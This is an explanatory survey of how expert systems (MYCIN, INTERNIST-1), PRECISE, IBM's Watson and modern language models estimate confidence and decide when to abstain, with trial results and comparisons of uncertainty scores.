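MYCIN works backward from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It collects every rule that bears on the goal and tries to establish each rule's conditions, using other rules where it can. When the rules can't supply a fact, it asks the doctor. If the doctor doesn't know, MYCIN skips the rule that needs that fact.

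MYCIN also treats a condition with a certainty of 0.2 or less as unknown, and the rule then has no effect. If the certainty for "anaerobic" in the example were 0.15, Rule 036 would add nothing to the case for *Bacteroides*, instead of adding 0.09. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, an account by MYCIN's developers, this cut-off was a practical way to stop the program from pursuing weak leads and asking doctors pointless questions. William Clancey, who worked on the program, interpreted it more strictly in a 1976 message, as the dividing line between knowing something and knowing nothing.

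The cut-off resembles an abstention threshold, but it applies to the steps of an argument rather than to the final advice. Certainty factors are also not probabilities, and some of them include the harm of missing a disease as well as its likelihood. For example, the rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burned patients because it often causes fatal infections and resists common antibiotics. MYCIN's score therefore included part of the penalty for an error that Chow's rule puts in the threshold.

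The combining formula could also make weak evidence look strong. Ten rules with a strength of 0.2 each combine to give 0.89, however much they overlap. An early version could also make strong evidence look weak, because it subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it. If eight or nine supporting rules brought a conclusion to 0.999, a single contrary rule of 0.8 would reduce it to 0.199, just below the cut-off. Around 1977 the developers adopted a formula that gives 0.99 for the same evidence.

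MYCIN's advice did not depend much on the exact values of its certainty factors. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded every rule's factor to a coarser scale and reran ten meningitis cases. When they rounded to the nearest 0.2, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the treatment in none. When they rounded to 0, 0.5 or 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three.

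This stability came largely from the medical task, in which one drug can cover several organisms. In a sample consultation that van Melle reproduces, MYCIN lists four possible identities for an organism and recommends gentamicin, which treats all four. A doctor can use that advice without knowing which identity is correct. A system that must answer with one name or date can't cover several possibilities at once. MYCIN's developers conceded that there would be reason to doubt its scores if it had needed to pick a single best diagnosis.

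### Two trials against doctors

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules chose the cases from hospital records, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous disease. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had received made a tenth set.

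Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 recommendations. They didn't know who had made each one, or that one prescriber was a computer program. A recommendation counted as acceptable if the specialist considered it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (out of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable cause |
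|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN led the highest-rated specialist by only two ratings, so the trial is better evidence that it matched the specialist than that it surpassed them. Scores were low throughout, partly because the raters disagreed with each other. MYCIN failed to win majority approval in three cases, where it had recommended penicillin alone and at least half of the raters wanted a different drug or a combination. Human prescribers missed a treatable cause seven times, five of them for one patient with tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN had an advantage in that case because its rules checked for rare diseases every time.

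INTERNIST-1, built at the University of Pittsburgh, was designed for a much wider field, the whole of internal medicine. After 15 person-years of work, it contained profiles of more than 500 diseases, which its developers estimated made up 70–75% of the major diagnoses in the field. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes how the system worked and how it performed on published cases.

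For each disease that might explain the patient's findings, INTERNIST-1 adds points for findings that suggest it. It subtracts points for expected findings that are absent and for findings that the disease can't explain. It gives a definite diagnosis if the leading disease has no competitors (other diseases that could account for the same findings) or is at least 90 points ahead of them. That margin is slightly more than the 80 points it adds for a finding that occurs in only one disease. If it runs out of useful questions first, it *defers*, a form of abstention in which it gives the doctor a ranked list of the candidates and reports that it can't decide between them.

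The trial used 19 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with 43 major diagnoses in total. Pathologists had later established most of the diagnoses. Miller and colleagues compared the program with the hospital's clinicians and with the experts the journal had asked to discuss each case. In the table, a tentative diagnosis is the first entry in a list left undecided, and the precision figures are calculated from the published counts.

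| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite and right | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Definite and wrong | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Precision of definite diagnoses | 77% | 74% | 73% |
| Tentative and right | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Tentative and wrong | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Precision of tentative diagnoses | 57% | 50% | 75% |
| Diagnoses missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |

INTERNIST-1 found fewer of the diagnoses than the doctors did, but its definite diagnoses were about as reliable as theirs. Its tentative ones were less reliable, which suggests that the 90-point rule separated stronger conclusions from weaker ones. The numbers are small, so one or two more errors would remove most of the differences in precision. Miller and colleagues judged the program too unreliable for clinical use, partly because it often attributed a finding to the wrong disease.

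The trial of INTERNIST-1 left out the cases that would have tested the program at the edge of its knowledge. Miller and colleagues started with 42 cases and rejected 23 because at least one major diagnosis was missing from the program. They considered such cases unfair, since INTERNIST-1 can't name a disease it has no profile for. That is reasonable in a test of the program's reasoning, but a doctor using it couldn't remove these cases beforehand. Even with 75% of diagnoses covered, the program has only a 42% chance (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) of containing all three diagnoses for a patient with three major diseases.

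### Did expert systems notice when they were out of their depth?

The best-known criticism of such programs is that they were *brittle*. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) argued in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that expert systems perform at a high level until a problem falls outside their knowledge base, and then fail abruptly. Human experts also get worse outside their specialties, but more gradually, because they can use general knowledge. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can try turning it off and on again, apply the principles of electronics, or recall a similar product.

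As an example of a ridiculous mistake, Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine a skin-disease program diagnosing measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. They had no measurements of how performance fell at the boundary of a program's knowledge, and they acknowledged having less hard evidence for the value of broad knowledge than for the value of specialized knowledge. The medical trials don't provide those measurements either, because every patient in the MYCIN trial had meningitis and the INTERNIST-1 trial excluded diseases missing from the program's knowledge base.

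But the way the programs worked supports part of the criticism. MYCIN did not first check whether a case was suitable. Its opening message, reproduced in *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, reads: "It is understood that you have a patient who may have an infection." The doctor therefore had to decide whether MYCIN applied.

If a user had consulted MYCIN about a car, it probably would not have diagnosed an infection. With no culture, stain or symptoms to report, the user would have answered most questions with "unknown", and MYCIN would have skipped the rules that depended on those answers. A patient whose illness resembles an infection is a harder test, because the findings can satisfy many of the rules' conditions even though the conclusion is wrong.

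MYCIN's developers worried about unusual combinations of findings. Victor Yu had given some of the meningitis rules very small certainty factors, such as 0.05 and 0.1, so that minor clues could accumulate. Under the combining formula, five clues of 0.05 together pass the cut-off of 0.2. Clancey objected that an expert who saw some of these clues together might find the combination nonsensical and ask what else was going on, while the program would add them up. Yu replied that the clues were independent pieces of evidence. They disagreed about whether a sum of separately reasonable rules can be trusted for a patient unlike any the rule writers had in mind.

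INTERNIST-1 was more prone to this problem because it based its decision on the leading disease's margin over its competitors, not on its total score. Suppose one disease has 150 points and its nearest competitor has 40. The lead is 110, so the program gives a definite diagnosis. An important finding that neither disease explains lowers both scores by 40 points, to 110 and 0, but the lead and the diagnosis stay the same. A finding that should suggest a disease missing from the program therefore has no effect on this decision. The program would then look for a second disease to explain the finding, but it had no way to withdraw the first.

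If the missing disease resembled several known ones about equally, their scores would be close and the program would defer. If it resembled only one, the program would probably diagnose that one. So Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that these programs lacked a general way to recognize unsuitable cases, but nobody had shown that performance always collapsed at the boundary. They proposed giving programs far more general knowledge. Another option is to define the boundary exactly and answer nothing outside it.

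### PRECISE and the provable question

*Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz, 2003) describes PRECISE, a program that translates English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. When PRECISE cannot reliably interpret a question, it asks the user to reword it. The researchers expected people to lose trust in a program that sometimes misread a question and returned a wrong answer, but to tolerate one that asked for a different wording.

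Suppose a database has a table of jobs with columns for description, platform and company, and someone asks, "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?" PRECISE drops words such as "the" and "on" and looks up the rest in a dictionary built from the database. "Jobs" matches the table, "system" is a synonym for the platform column, and "Unix" is a value in that column. "HP" is ambiguous because it appears as both a company and a platform. PRECISE can use each column only once, and "Unix" fits only the platform column, so "HP" must be the company. The word "what" then matches the remaining column, and PRECISE requests the descriptions of jobs where the company is HP and the platform is Unix.

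Popescu and colleagues call a question *semantically tractable* if PRECISE can interpret it in this way. Slightly simplified, the definition has these requirements:

- The program can divide the whole question into distinct words or phrases that it recognizes, with nothing left over except words like "the". At least one must be a question word such as "what" or "where".
- Each word or phrase matches a different element of the database, which may be a table, a column or a value.
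- Each column name goes with a value from that column, and each table name goes with a column or value from that table. A grammatical analysis of the sentence must confirm that the paired words belong together.

A value may appear without its column name. In "French restaurants", for instance, "French" is enough to indicate the column for cuisine.

PRECISE searches for an interpretation by solving a flow problem, in which one unit must pass from each value word through a network to a suitable column. The value words in the example are "what", "HP" and "Unix". If "HP" is read as the company, all three units get through. If it is read as the platform, the unit from "Unix" is blocked, so the program rejects that reading.

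Popescu and colleagues prove that for any tractable question, PRECISE finds every interpretation that meets the requirements and no others. If it finds more than one, it asks the user to choose. For example, in "What are the systems analyst jobs in Austin?", "systems analyst" could be a job title, or "systems" could be a field and "analyst" the title. If no interpretation meets the requirements, PRECISE declines the question and asks for a paraphrase.

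PRECISE's developers tested it on three databases, with several hundred questions for each, collected by another research group. It answered 97% of the questions about restaurants, 88% of those about jobs and 77.5% of those about geography. Every query it produced matched the one an expert had written by hand, so the observed error rate on the questions it answered was zero. (No errors in 300 answers, for example, would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1%.) Some of the questions it answered were fairly complicated, such as "What is the largest city in the state with the smallest population?"

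PRECISE rejected questions for different reasons. One was about the population density of major US cities, but the database had densities only for states, so no system could have answered it from that database. Another was about the neighborhoods of Chicago, and PRECISE rejected it because "neighborhood" wasn't in its dictionary. It rejects any question with an unknown word, since one word can change the meaning of a sentence.

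A competing program that learned from examples answered slightly more questions than PRECISE but made errors. Microsoft's English Query answered fewer and made many more errors. Both ignored parts of a question that they couldn't interpret. Popescu and colleagues then collected 70 new questions for each database from graduate students. The learning program's precision fell by an average of 5.6%, while PRECISE still made no errors. This fits PRECISE's design, in which unfamiliar wording should reduce coverage but not precision. The comparison covered only precision, so it doesn't show how many of the new questions PRECISE answered.

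The proof assumes that the dictionary and the grammatical analysis are correct, and a mistake in either can make a wrong interpretation count as valid. For example, the dictionary treats "town" as a synonym for "city", so a user who means only small towns could get an answer about cities. The proof also doesn't cover whether the facts in the database are true.

Grammar was a practical problem as well, because PRECISE used a separate statistical parser to analyze sentences. Such parsers learn from large collections of sentences that people have labelled, and labelling a new collection for each database is too expensive. In *Modern Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, Popescu, Armanasu and colleagues retrained the parser slightly and used PRECISE's model of the database to deal with parsing problems. Their *PRECISE on ATIS* (2004) reported 93.8% accuracy on ATIS, a benchmark of questions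 about air travel. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the remaining 6.2% were wrong answers or rejections.

PRECISE works because a database has a limited number of tables, columns and values, and its users mostly ask about those. A general-knowledge quiz has no such limit on its subjects. Modern systems that answer only from a set of documents have a similar aim to PRECISE, although ordinary text is much harder to check than a database.

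### How Watson turned evidence into confidence

IBM built Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show in which contestants gain a clue's dollar value for a right answer and lose it for a wrong one. Ferrucci and colleagues examined 20,000 clues and found 2,500 different words for the type of answer wanted, such as "city", "author" or "maneuver". The 200 most common types covered fewer than half of the clues, so rules written only for those types would have missed most clues.

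Watson first searches its stored texts and databases for possible answers, usually finding several hundred. It had no internet access during play. A quick filter reduces these answers to about 100, and Watson then searches for evidence about each one. More than 50 scoring programs rate the evidence. Some check dates or places, while others check whether the source is reliable or whether the answer is the right type of thing.

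One clue was "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and Watson found a passage stating that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A scorer that counts matching words rates Ford and Nixon almost equally. Another compares the grammatical roles in the clue and the passage, and gives Nixon a higher score because he received the pardon. Watson also combines the evidence for different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe".

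Murdock and Tesauro's *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson* explains how Watson combines all these scores into one confidence value. Watson multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results to get a total E, and converts E to a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−E). A total of 0 gives a confidence of 50%, a total of 2 gives 88%, and a total of −2 gives 12%. IBM obtained the weights from 25,000 old clues with known answers. The team also tried more complicated methods, including neural networks, but this formula worked best.

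MYCIN also added up evidence, but experts chose its certainty factors one rule at a time. Watson's weights were based on how useful each kind of evidence had been on real clues, and it used them to estimate the probability that an answer was right, which could be compared directly with a threshold. The training also helped when the right answer wasn't among the candidates, a problem INTERNIST-1 couldn't handle. Watson's top 250 candidates didn't include the right answer for about 15% of clues. It could not answer these correctly, but if the evidence for every candidate was weak, its confidence would be low and it would not answer.

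### Text search, database lookup and the combined system

Ferrucci and colleagues compared two simple systems that show why Watson needed many kinds of evidence. The first searched text for the words in the clue, proposed the titles of the documents it found as answers, and used the search engine's scores as its confidence in them. The second searched a database for things connected to the names in the clue.

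Text search got more answers right when both systems had to answer every clue, because text covers more subjects than a database does. But its precision hardly rose when it answered only its highest-scoring clues. Precision even dipped at the very highest scores, because the search engine gave such scores to short queries with too little information to find the right answer. The database system was more precise on the clues it could interpret, but its precision fell quickly as it answered more of them.

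Looking up the answer directly in a database worked for fewer than 2% of *Jeopardy!* clues. Even a system that recognized all the most common relationships, such as "borders" or "was written by", could have used them on at most about 25% of clues. PRECISE answered most questions on its test databases because the questions concerned what those databases contained. The difference in coverage came from the questions, so a coverage figure means little without knowing who chose the questions.

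IBM began its work on *Jeopardy!* with an earlier question-answering system, PIQUANT. Four people had worked on it for six years, and it ranked among the best systems in the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public evaluations. After four weeks of adapting it to the game, IBM tested it on 500 clues. PIQUANT got 13% right when it answered all of them, and 47% right on the 5% it was most confident about. Since it had correct answers to 13% of the clues, a perfect confidence ranking would have made all of that 5% right. Its confidence scores were useful, but not nearly good enough to play the game.

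| | Share of clues answered | Precision | Wrong answers per 100 clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, most confident answers | 5% | 47% | 3 |
| PIQUANT, all answers | 100% | 13% | 87 |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | 70% | 21 |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | 85% | 10.5 |
| Typical winning contestant | 40–50% | 85–95% | 2–7.5 |
| Ken Jennings, during 74 wins in a row | 62% | 92% | 5 |

Between 2008 and 2010, Watson's risk at 70% coverage fell from 30% to 15%, so its right answers rose from 49 to 59.5 per 100 clues. Because coverage was the same, the risk-coverage curve itself had improved. A test by Murdock and Tesauro suggests that the components that check an answer's type improved both the answers and the confidence scores. Adding them raised precision when Watson answered every clue, and raised it more when it could skip the 30% of clues with the lowest confidence.

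The human figures come from the winners of nearly 2,000 games and aren't directly comparable with Watson's, which come from tests without opponents. In a game, contestants can answer only if they buzz in before their opponents, so a winner who answered 45% of the clues may have known many more. Watson's figures show that it had roughly reached the standard needed to compete, but not that it could answer more clues than a champion could. Watson also had to be fast. A single processor had needed two hours per clue, so IBM spread the work over 2,500 processor cores, which cut the time to 3–5 seconds.

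### Why Watson's threshold moved

Watson normally tried to answer a Jeopardy! clue when its confidence was at least 50%, as Lenchner explains in *Knowing what it knows*. At 50%, a player breaks even on average if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains. But the aim is to win the game, and near the end a dollar can affect the chance of winning much more or much less than usual.

Suppose Watson has $20,000, its nearest rival has $7,500, and one $2,000 clue remains before the final round, in which players can bet everything they have. If Watson stays silent, the rival can reach at most $9,500 and then double it to $19,000, so Watson can bet nothing and win. If Watson answers wrongly, it drops to $18,000 and the rival could overtake it. Watson should therefore not answer, even with 99% confidence.

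Suppose Watson has $9,000 and the leader has $20,000. If Watson doesn't answer, it can reach only $18,000 in the final round, and the leader can win by betting nothing. A right answer would bring Watson to $11,000 and give it a chance to win, so answering makes sense even if its confidence is only 30%. Murdock and Tesauro describe how Watson estimated such effects near the end of a game by simulating how the rest might go.

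Some clues, called Daily Doubles, require one player to answer and bar the others from doing so. That player chooses how much to bet before seeing the clue, so Watson could limit its losses by betting less when it was likely to be wrong.

Watson also adjusted its confidence during the game. It could misinterpret a category title that was a pun, so it used the correct answers to earlier clues to check its interpretation and estimate how well it was doing in the category. Once the Daily Doubles were gone, it tended to start with low-value clues in categories that still had high-value ones, which gave it this information at less risk. MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 had no comparable way to detect that a set of questions was unusually difficult for them. Watson's method was limited, and it depended on the host revealing the correct answer soon after each clue.

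### Moving Watson to different questions

The team also tested DeepQA, the general design behind Watson, on questions from TREC, a different evaluation in which answers had to come from a particular collection of documents. In 2008 DeepQA got more than 50% of *Jeopardy!* clues right but only about 35% of TREC questions, even though the TREC questions were worded much more simply. It did worse on TREC because its components and weights suited *Jeopardy!*.

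The team then added parts of PIQUANT and OpenEphyra, an open-source system designed for TREC. They also retrained the weights on TREC questions, so that evidence useful for those questions would count for more. This took a few weeks and raised accuracy to over 60%. The two older systems scored below 50% on TREC, the task they were built for, and below 15% on *Jeopardy!*.

When the team repeated the experiment in 2010, DeepQA scored 51% on TREC before adaptation and 67% after, nearly the same as its accuracy on *Jeopardy!*. Two years of work on the quiz had therefore also improved its performance on other questions. Because the team changed both the components and the weights during adaptation, the results don't show how much each contributed to the 16-point gain.

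Recovery required questions with known answers from the new domain, which a system doesn't have when an unfamiliar question first arrives. The TREC results also show accuracy only at full coverage. If DeepQA's confidence had fallen with its accuracy in 2008, it could have maintained its precision by answering fewer questions, but if its confidence had stayed high, it would have given more wrong answers at the old threshold.

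## How can a language model tell that its answer is likely to be wrong?

Watson's confidence came from separate programs that rated the evidence for each candidate answer. Developers train a language model to continue text, and it writes an answer piece by piece, so it usually has no such evidence to rate. Its confidence score has to come instead from the probabilities it calculates while writing, the answers it gives when asked the same question again, its own assessment of the answer, or the activity inside the model. The most demanding of these scores takes about eleven times as much computation as the least demanding, and none is best for every model and every kind of question.

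### The probability of the words

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, which can serve as a confidence score. The model calculates the token probabilities anyway, so the score takes almost no extra computation, but some commercial services don't reveal them.

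Long answers get lower products than short ones, because every extra token multiplies in another number below 1. Developers often correct for this by using the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, but this can hide a low probability on an important word. Suppose a model answers "United States of America" and gives "United", the only word that matters here, a probability of 0.3 and each of the other three words 0.99. The product is 0.29, but the geometric mean is 0.73.

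Even so, the average can help separate right answers from wrong ones. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) used it to score short factual answers from six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The average had an AUROC (the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one) between 0.73 and 0.86.

Word probability also mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. A model that strongly favours one answer may still divide its probability among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so each version has a lower probability than the answer they share.

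### Agreement among repeated answers

One way around the wording problem is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree in meaning. *Semantic entropy* turns this agreement into a number. Zhang and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. The model gives its answer in the usual way. This is the answer the user may see.
2. The model answers the question ten more times, choosing its tokens partly at random, so that it can give different answers.
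3. A program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
4. If a share p of the answers falls in a group, that group contributes −p ln p. The sum over all groups is the semantic entropy, and a lower value means more confidence.

Suppose seven of ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. These groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23 to the semantic entropy, for a total of 0.80.

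| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten agree | 0 |
| Five give one answer, five another | 0.69 |
| Seven, two and one | 0.80 |
| All ten differ | 2.30 |

Without step 3, seven differently worded versions of "Canberra" would count as seven different answers, and the entropy would be 2.30. The table also shows that semantic entropy differs from the popularity of the leading answer. A five–five split has lower semantic entropy than a seven–two–one split, although its leading answer has less support.

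In this version, a question gets the same score whichever answer the user will see. If the original answer had been Sydney, the score would still be 0.80.

The main drawback of sampling several answers is the extra computation. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which compares uncertainty scores for models that handle both images and text, reports that ten samples take 11 times as much computation as a single answer, and five take 6 times as much. Comparing the meanings of the answers can add to this.

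### Asking the model about its answer

A method that takes less compute is to show the model the question and its proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true. The developer compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" instead of relying on the model's written reply. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Researchers call this score *P(True)*, or self-verification. The method needs a second run of the model, so it takes about twice as much compute as answering alone.

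The model can also state its confidence in words or as a percentage. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* lists ten phrases, from "No chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). A user can request this *stated confidence* from any chatbot without access to its probabilities, and including it with the answer takes almost no extra computation.

However, stated confidence is coarse. If a model calls half its answers "Almost certain", the phrase alone gives no way to choose the most reliable 30% of them.

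### Reading the model's activations

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which it updates in each layer. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, each list has 5,376 numbers. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether the model's answer is right.

To build one, a developer collects the model's answers to thousands of questions with known answers, marks each as right or wrong, and records the activations at the end of each answer. The simplest probe then multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability, using the same formula that Watson used for its evidence scores. (Kamath and colleagues trained a different kind of classifier, a random forest, for a similar purpose.)

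A trained probe adds very little computation to each answer. But it requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial models don't have, and someone has to mark the training answers as correct or incorrect. Further training changes the model's activations, so the developer should refit the probe afterward.

| Score | What it requires | Approximate cost of answer and score |
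|---|---|---|
| Word probability | Token probabilities | 1× |
| Stated confidence | The model's reply | 1× |
| P(True) | Token probabilities and a second prompt | 2× |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | Repeated replies and a way to compare meanings | 11×, plus the comparisons |
| Probe | Activations and marked answers | 1×, after training |

### Which score ranks answers best?

Zhang and colleagues compared scores on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. For each pairing of model and question set, they used each score to withhold the same number of low-scoring answers. On average, 59% of the answers withheld using word probability were wrong, compared with 75% for P(True) and 85% for semantic entropy.

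The models' error rates, worked out from the published risks, average about 55%, so word probability did only slightly better than withholding answers at random would have. A likely reason is that these models reasoned in writing before answering. Once the reasoning has named an answer, the model repeats it with high probability, whether or not it is right. Sampling restarts the reasoning each time and can lead to a different answer. Asaria and colleagues scored answers that models gave without a long chain of reasoning, which may be why they got much better results from word probability.

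A probe did about as well as semantic entropy in the same experiments. Averaged over one set of matched coverage levels, the risk was 31.5% with the probe and 31.3% with semantic entropy. The probe would be far cheaper to run for a service that answers millions of questions.

Semantic entropy outperforms a measure based on word probabilities on some question sets but not others. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs in six settings for each of several question sets. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, semantic entropy scored 0.74–0.81 and the word-based measure scored 0.72–0.77. On another set, semantic entropy scored 0.82–0.84 and the word-based measure scored 0.85–0.88. P(True) was erratic, ranging from 0.53 to 0.87 on that second set alone.

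Every score can fail when the model is too weak for the questions. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports results for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. On one question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 and stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.60. On a harder set, semantic entropy fell to 0.54, and both P(True) and stated confidence were just below 0.5, which is chance level. Nearly all of the model's answers on the harder set were wrong, so there were few right answers to pick out.

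### When does self-verification help?

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested self-verification on two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (hard school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Phalod took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, instead of having the model write one, and used that option's share of the total probability as the confidence score. One version averaged the probabilities of each option's tokens, and the other used the probability of the whole option. Phalod tested self-verification on the answers chosen by the averaged version.

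| Qwen-7B | AUROC, ARC-Challenge | Coverage at 10% error, ARC-Challenge | AUROC, TruthfulQA | Coverage at 10% error, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probability | 0.56 | 0.9% | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Self-verification | 0.89 | 46.3% | 0.67 | 0.3% |
| Whole-option probability | 0.75 | 33.4% | 0.74 | 11.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, self-verification raised the share of questions that Qwen-7B could answer with an error rate of at most 10% from 0.9% to 46.3%. Most of that gain came from replacing a very poor confidence score, since using the probability of the whole option raised the share to 33.4% without a second run of the model. On TruthfulQA, whole-option probability did much better than self-verification.

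The two ways of calculating probability sometimes choose different answers, so their results depend on those choices as well as on the confidence scores. Whole-option probability was worse at ranking its answers, but at 80% coverage on ARC-Challenge it had a lower risk than self-verification (24% against 27%), probably because more of its answers were correct before any were withheld.

Results also varied with the model and the wording of the prompt. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.36 when verifying its own answers on TruthfulQA. It usually rated wrong answers as more likely to be true than right ones, so filtering by these ratings would have made its output less reliable. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B did worse than chance at self-verification on ARC-Challenge, although it is about as large as Qwen-7B. Rewording the verification prompt raised a smaller Qwen model's AUROC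 on TruthfulQA from 0.55 to 0.62.

A stronger model can still overrate its own answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B correctly answered 75.5% of more than 7,000 trivia questions. Its stated confidence and word probability were almost equally good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76. Stated confidence was better calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.13 against 0.20.

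The experimenters then showed the model its own answers and asked it to judge, yes or no, whether each was right. It approved 98% of the right answers but also 68% of the wrong ones. If a system withheld every answer the model rejected, coverage would be about 91% and risk would fall from 24.5% to 18%. This is a good tradeoff because it would remove about five wrong answers for each right one lost, but most of the errors would remain. A developer who wanted to catch more of them could use the probability the model assigned to "yes" instead of its verdict and set a stricter threshold.

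Given these results, it makes sense to test scores on the intended model and questions before choosing one. A probe is a good first choice for a developer who has the activations and enough marked answers. For someone who can see only the model's replies, repeated sampling is usually worth comparing with stated confidence, even though it takes more computation. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* found that sampling methods were clearly best for long answers about images, where stated confidence ranked answers little better than chance.

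### What happens inside the model

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found patterns of activity inside language models that indicate whether a model recognizes a person or thing as one it can recall facts about. By artificially strengthening these patterns, they could make a model refuse questions about things it recognized or invent facts about things it didn't.

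In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a partial copy of the model out of *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to ideas people can name. They used the copy to find which features affected the reply, then tested their explanation by changing those features in the real model.

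"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examined what makes Claude 3.5 Haiku answer or decline a question. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologized and didn't name one. A group of "can't answer" features inside the model drove this reply. These features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball".

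The researchers then switched on the known-answer features for the question about Batkin, and the model named an apparently random sport. When they suppressed the same features for the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

This mechanism can go wrong when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact in question. Asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the known-answer features, which partly suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without this intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large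 language model* (2025) calls errors like the Karpathy answer misfires.

The explanation is incomplete. Activating the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the researchers often had to change features far beyond their normal levels to see an effect. They say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from those successes.

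Recognition happens before the model answers, but the model also evaluates its answer after writing it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes experiments that blocked the flow of information between positions in the text in Gemma 3 27B and two smaller models. The models gathered information from the answer, stored an evaluation of it at the next token, and retrieved that evaluation when a prompt later asked for a confidence rating. Word probabilities accounted for only part of the evaluation, so stated confidence reflects more than how probable the words were.

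The stored evaluation may reflect whether the model will abstain more than whether its answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), probes that read Gemma 4's activations just after an answer predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Changing part of this activity also changed how often the model abstained. A high AUROC for predicting abstention therefore doesn't mean that the model abstains on the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

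### Why models answer unanswerable questions

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three sets of questions. Some questions were unanswerable, for example because the accompanying passage didn't contain the answer.

Just before a model writes its first token, it scores every token it could use. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive difference suggests that the model will answer, and the sign of the difference correctly predicted whether the model answered or abstained about 98% of the time.

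The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models carried information about which questions had answers. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, which means the models leaned towards answering them.

To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each of the model's main components. They tuned all the gates together to favour answering answerable questions and abstaining on the others, while pushing every gate towards open in one run and towards closed in another. Gates on irrelevant components moved with the push, while those on relevant components resisted it. Typically, about 5% of the components were relevant.

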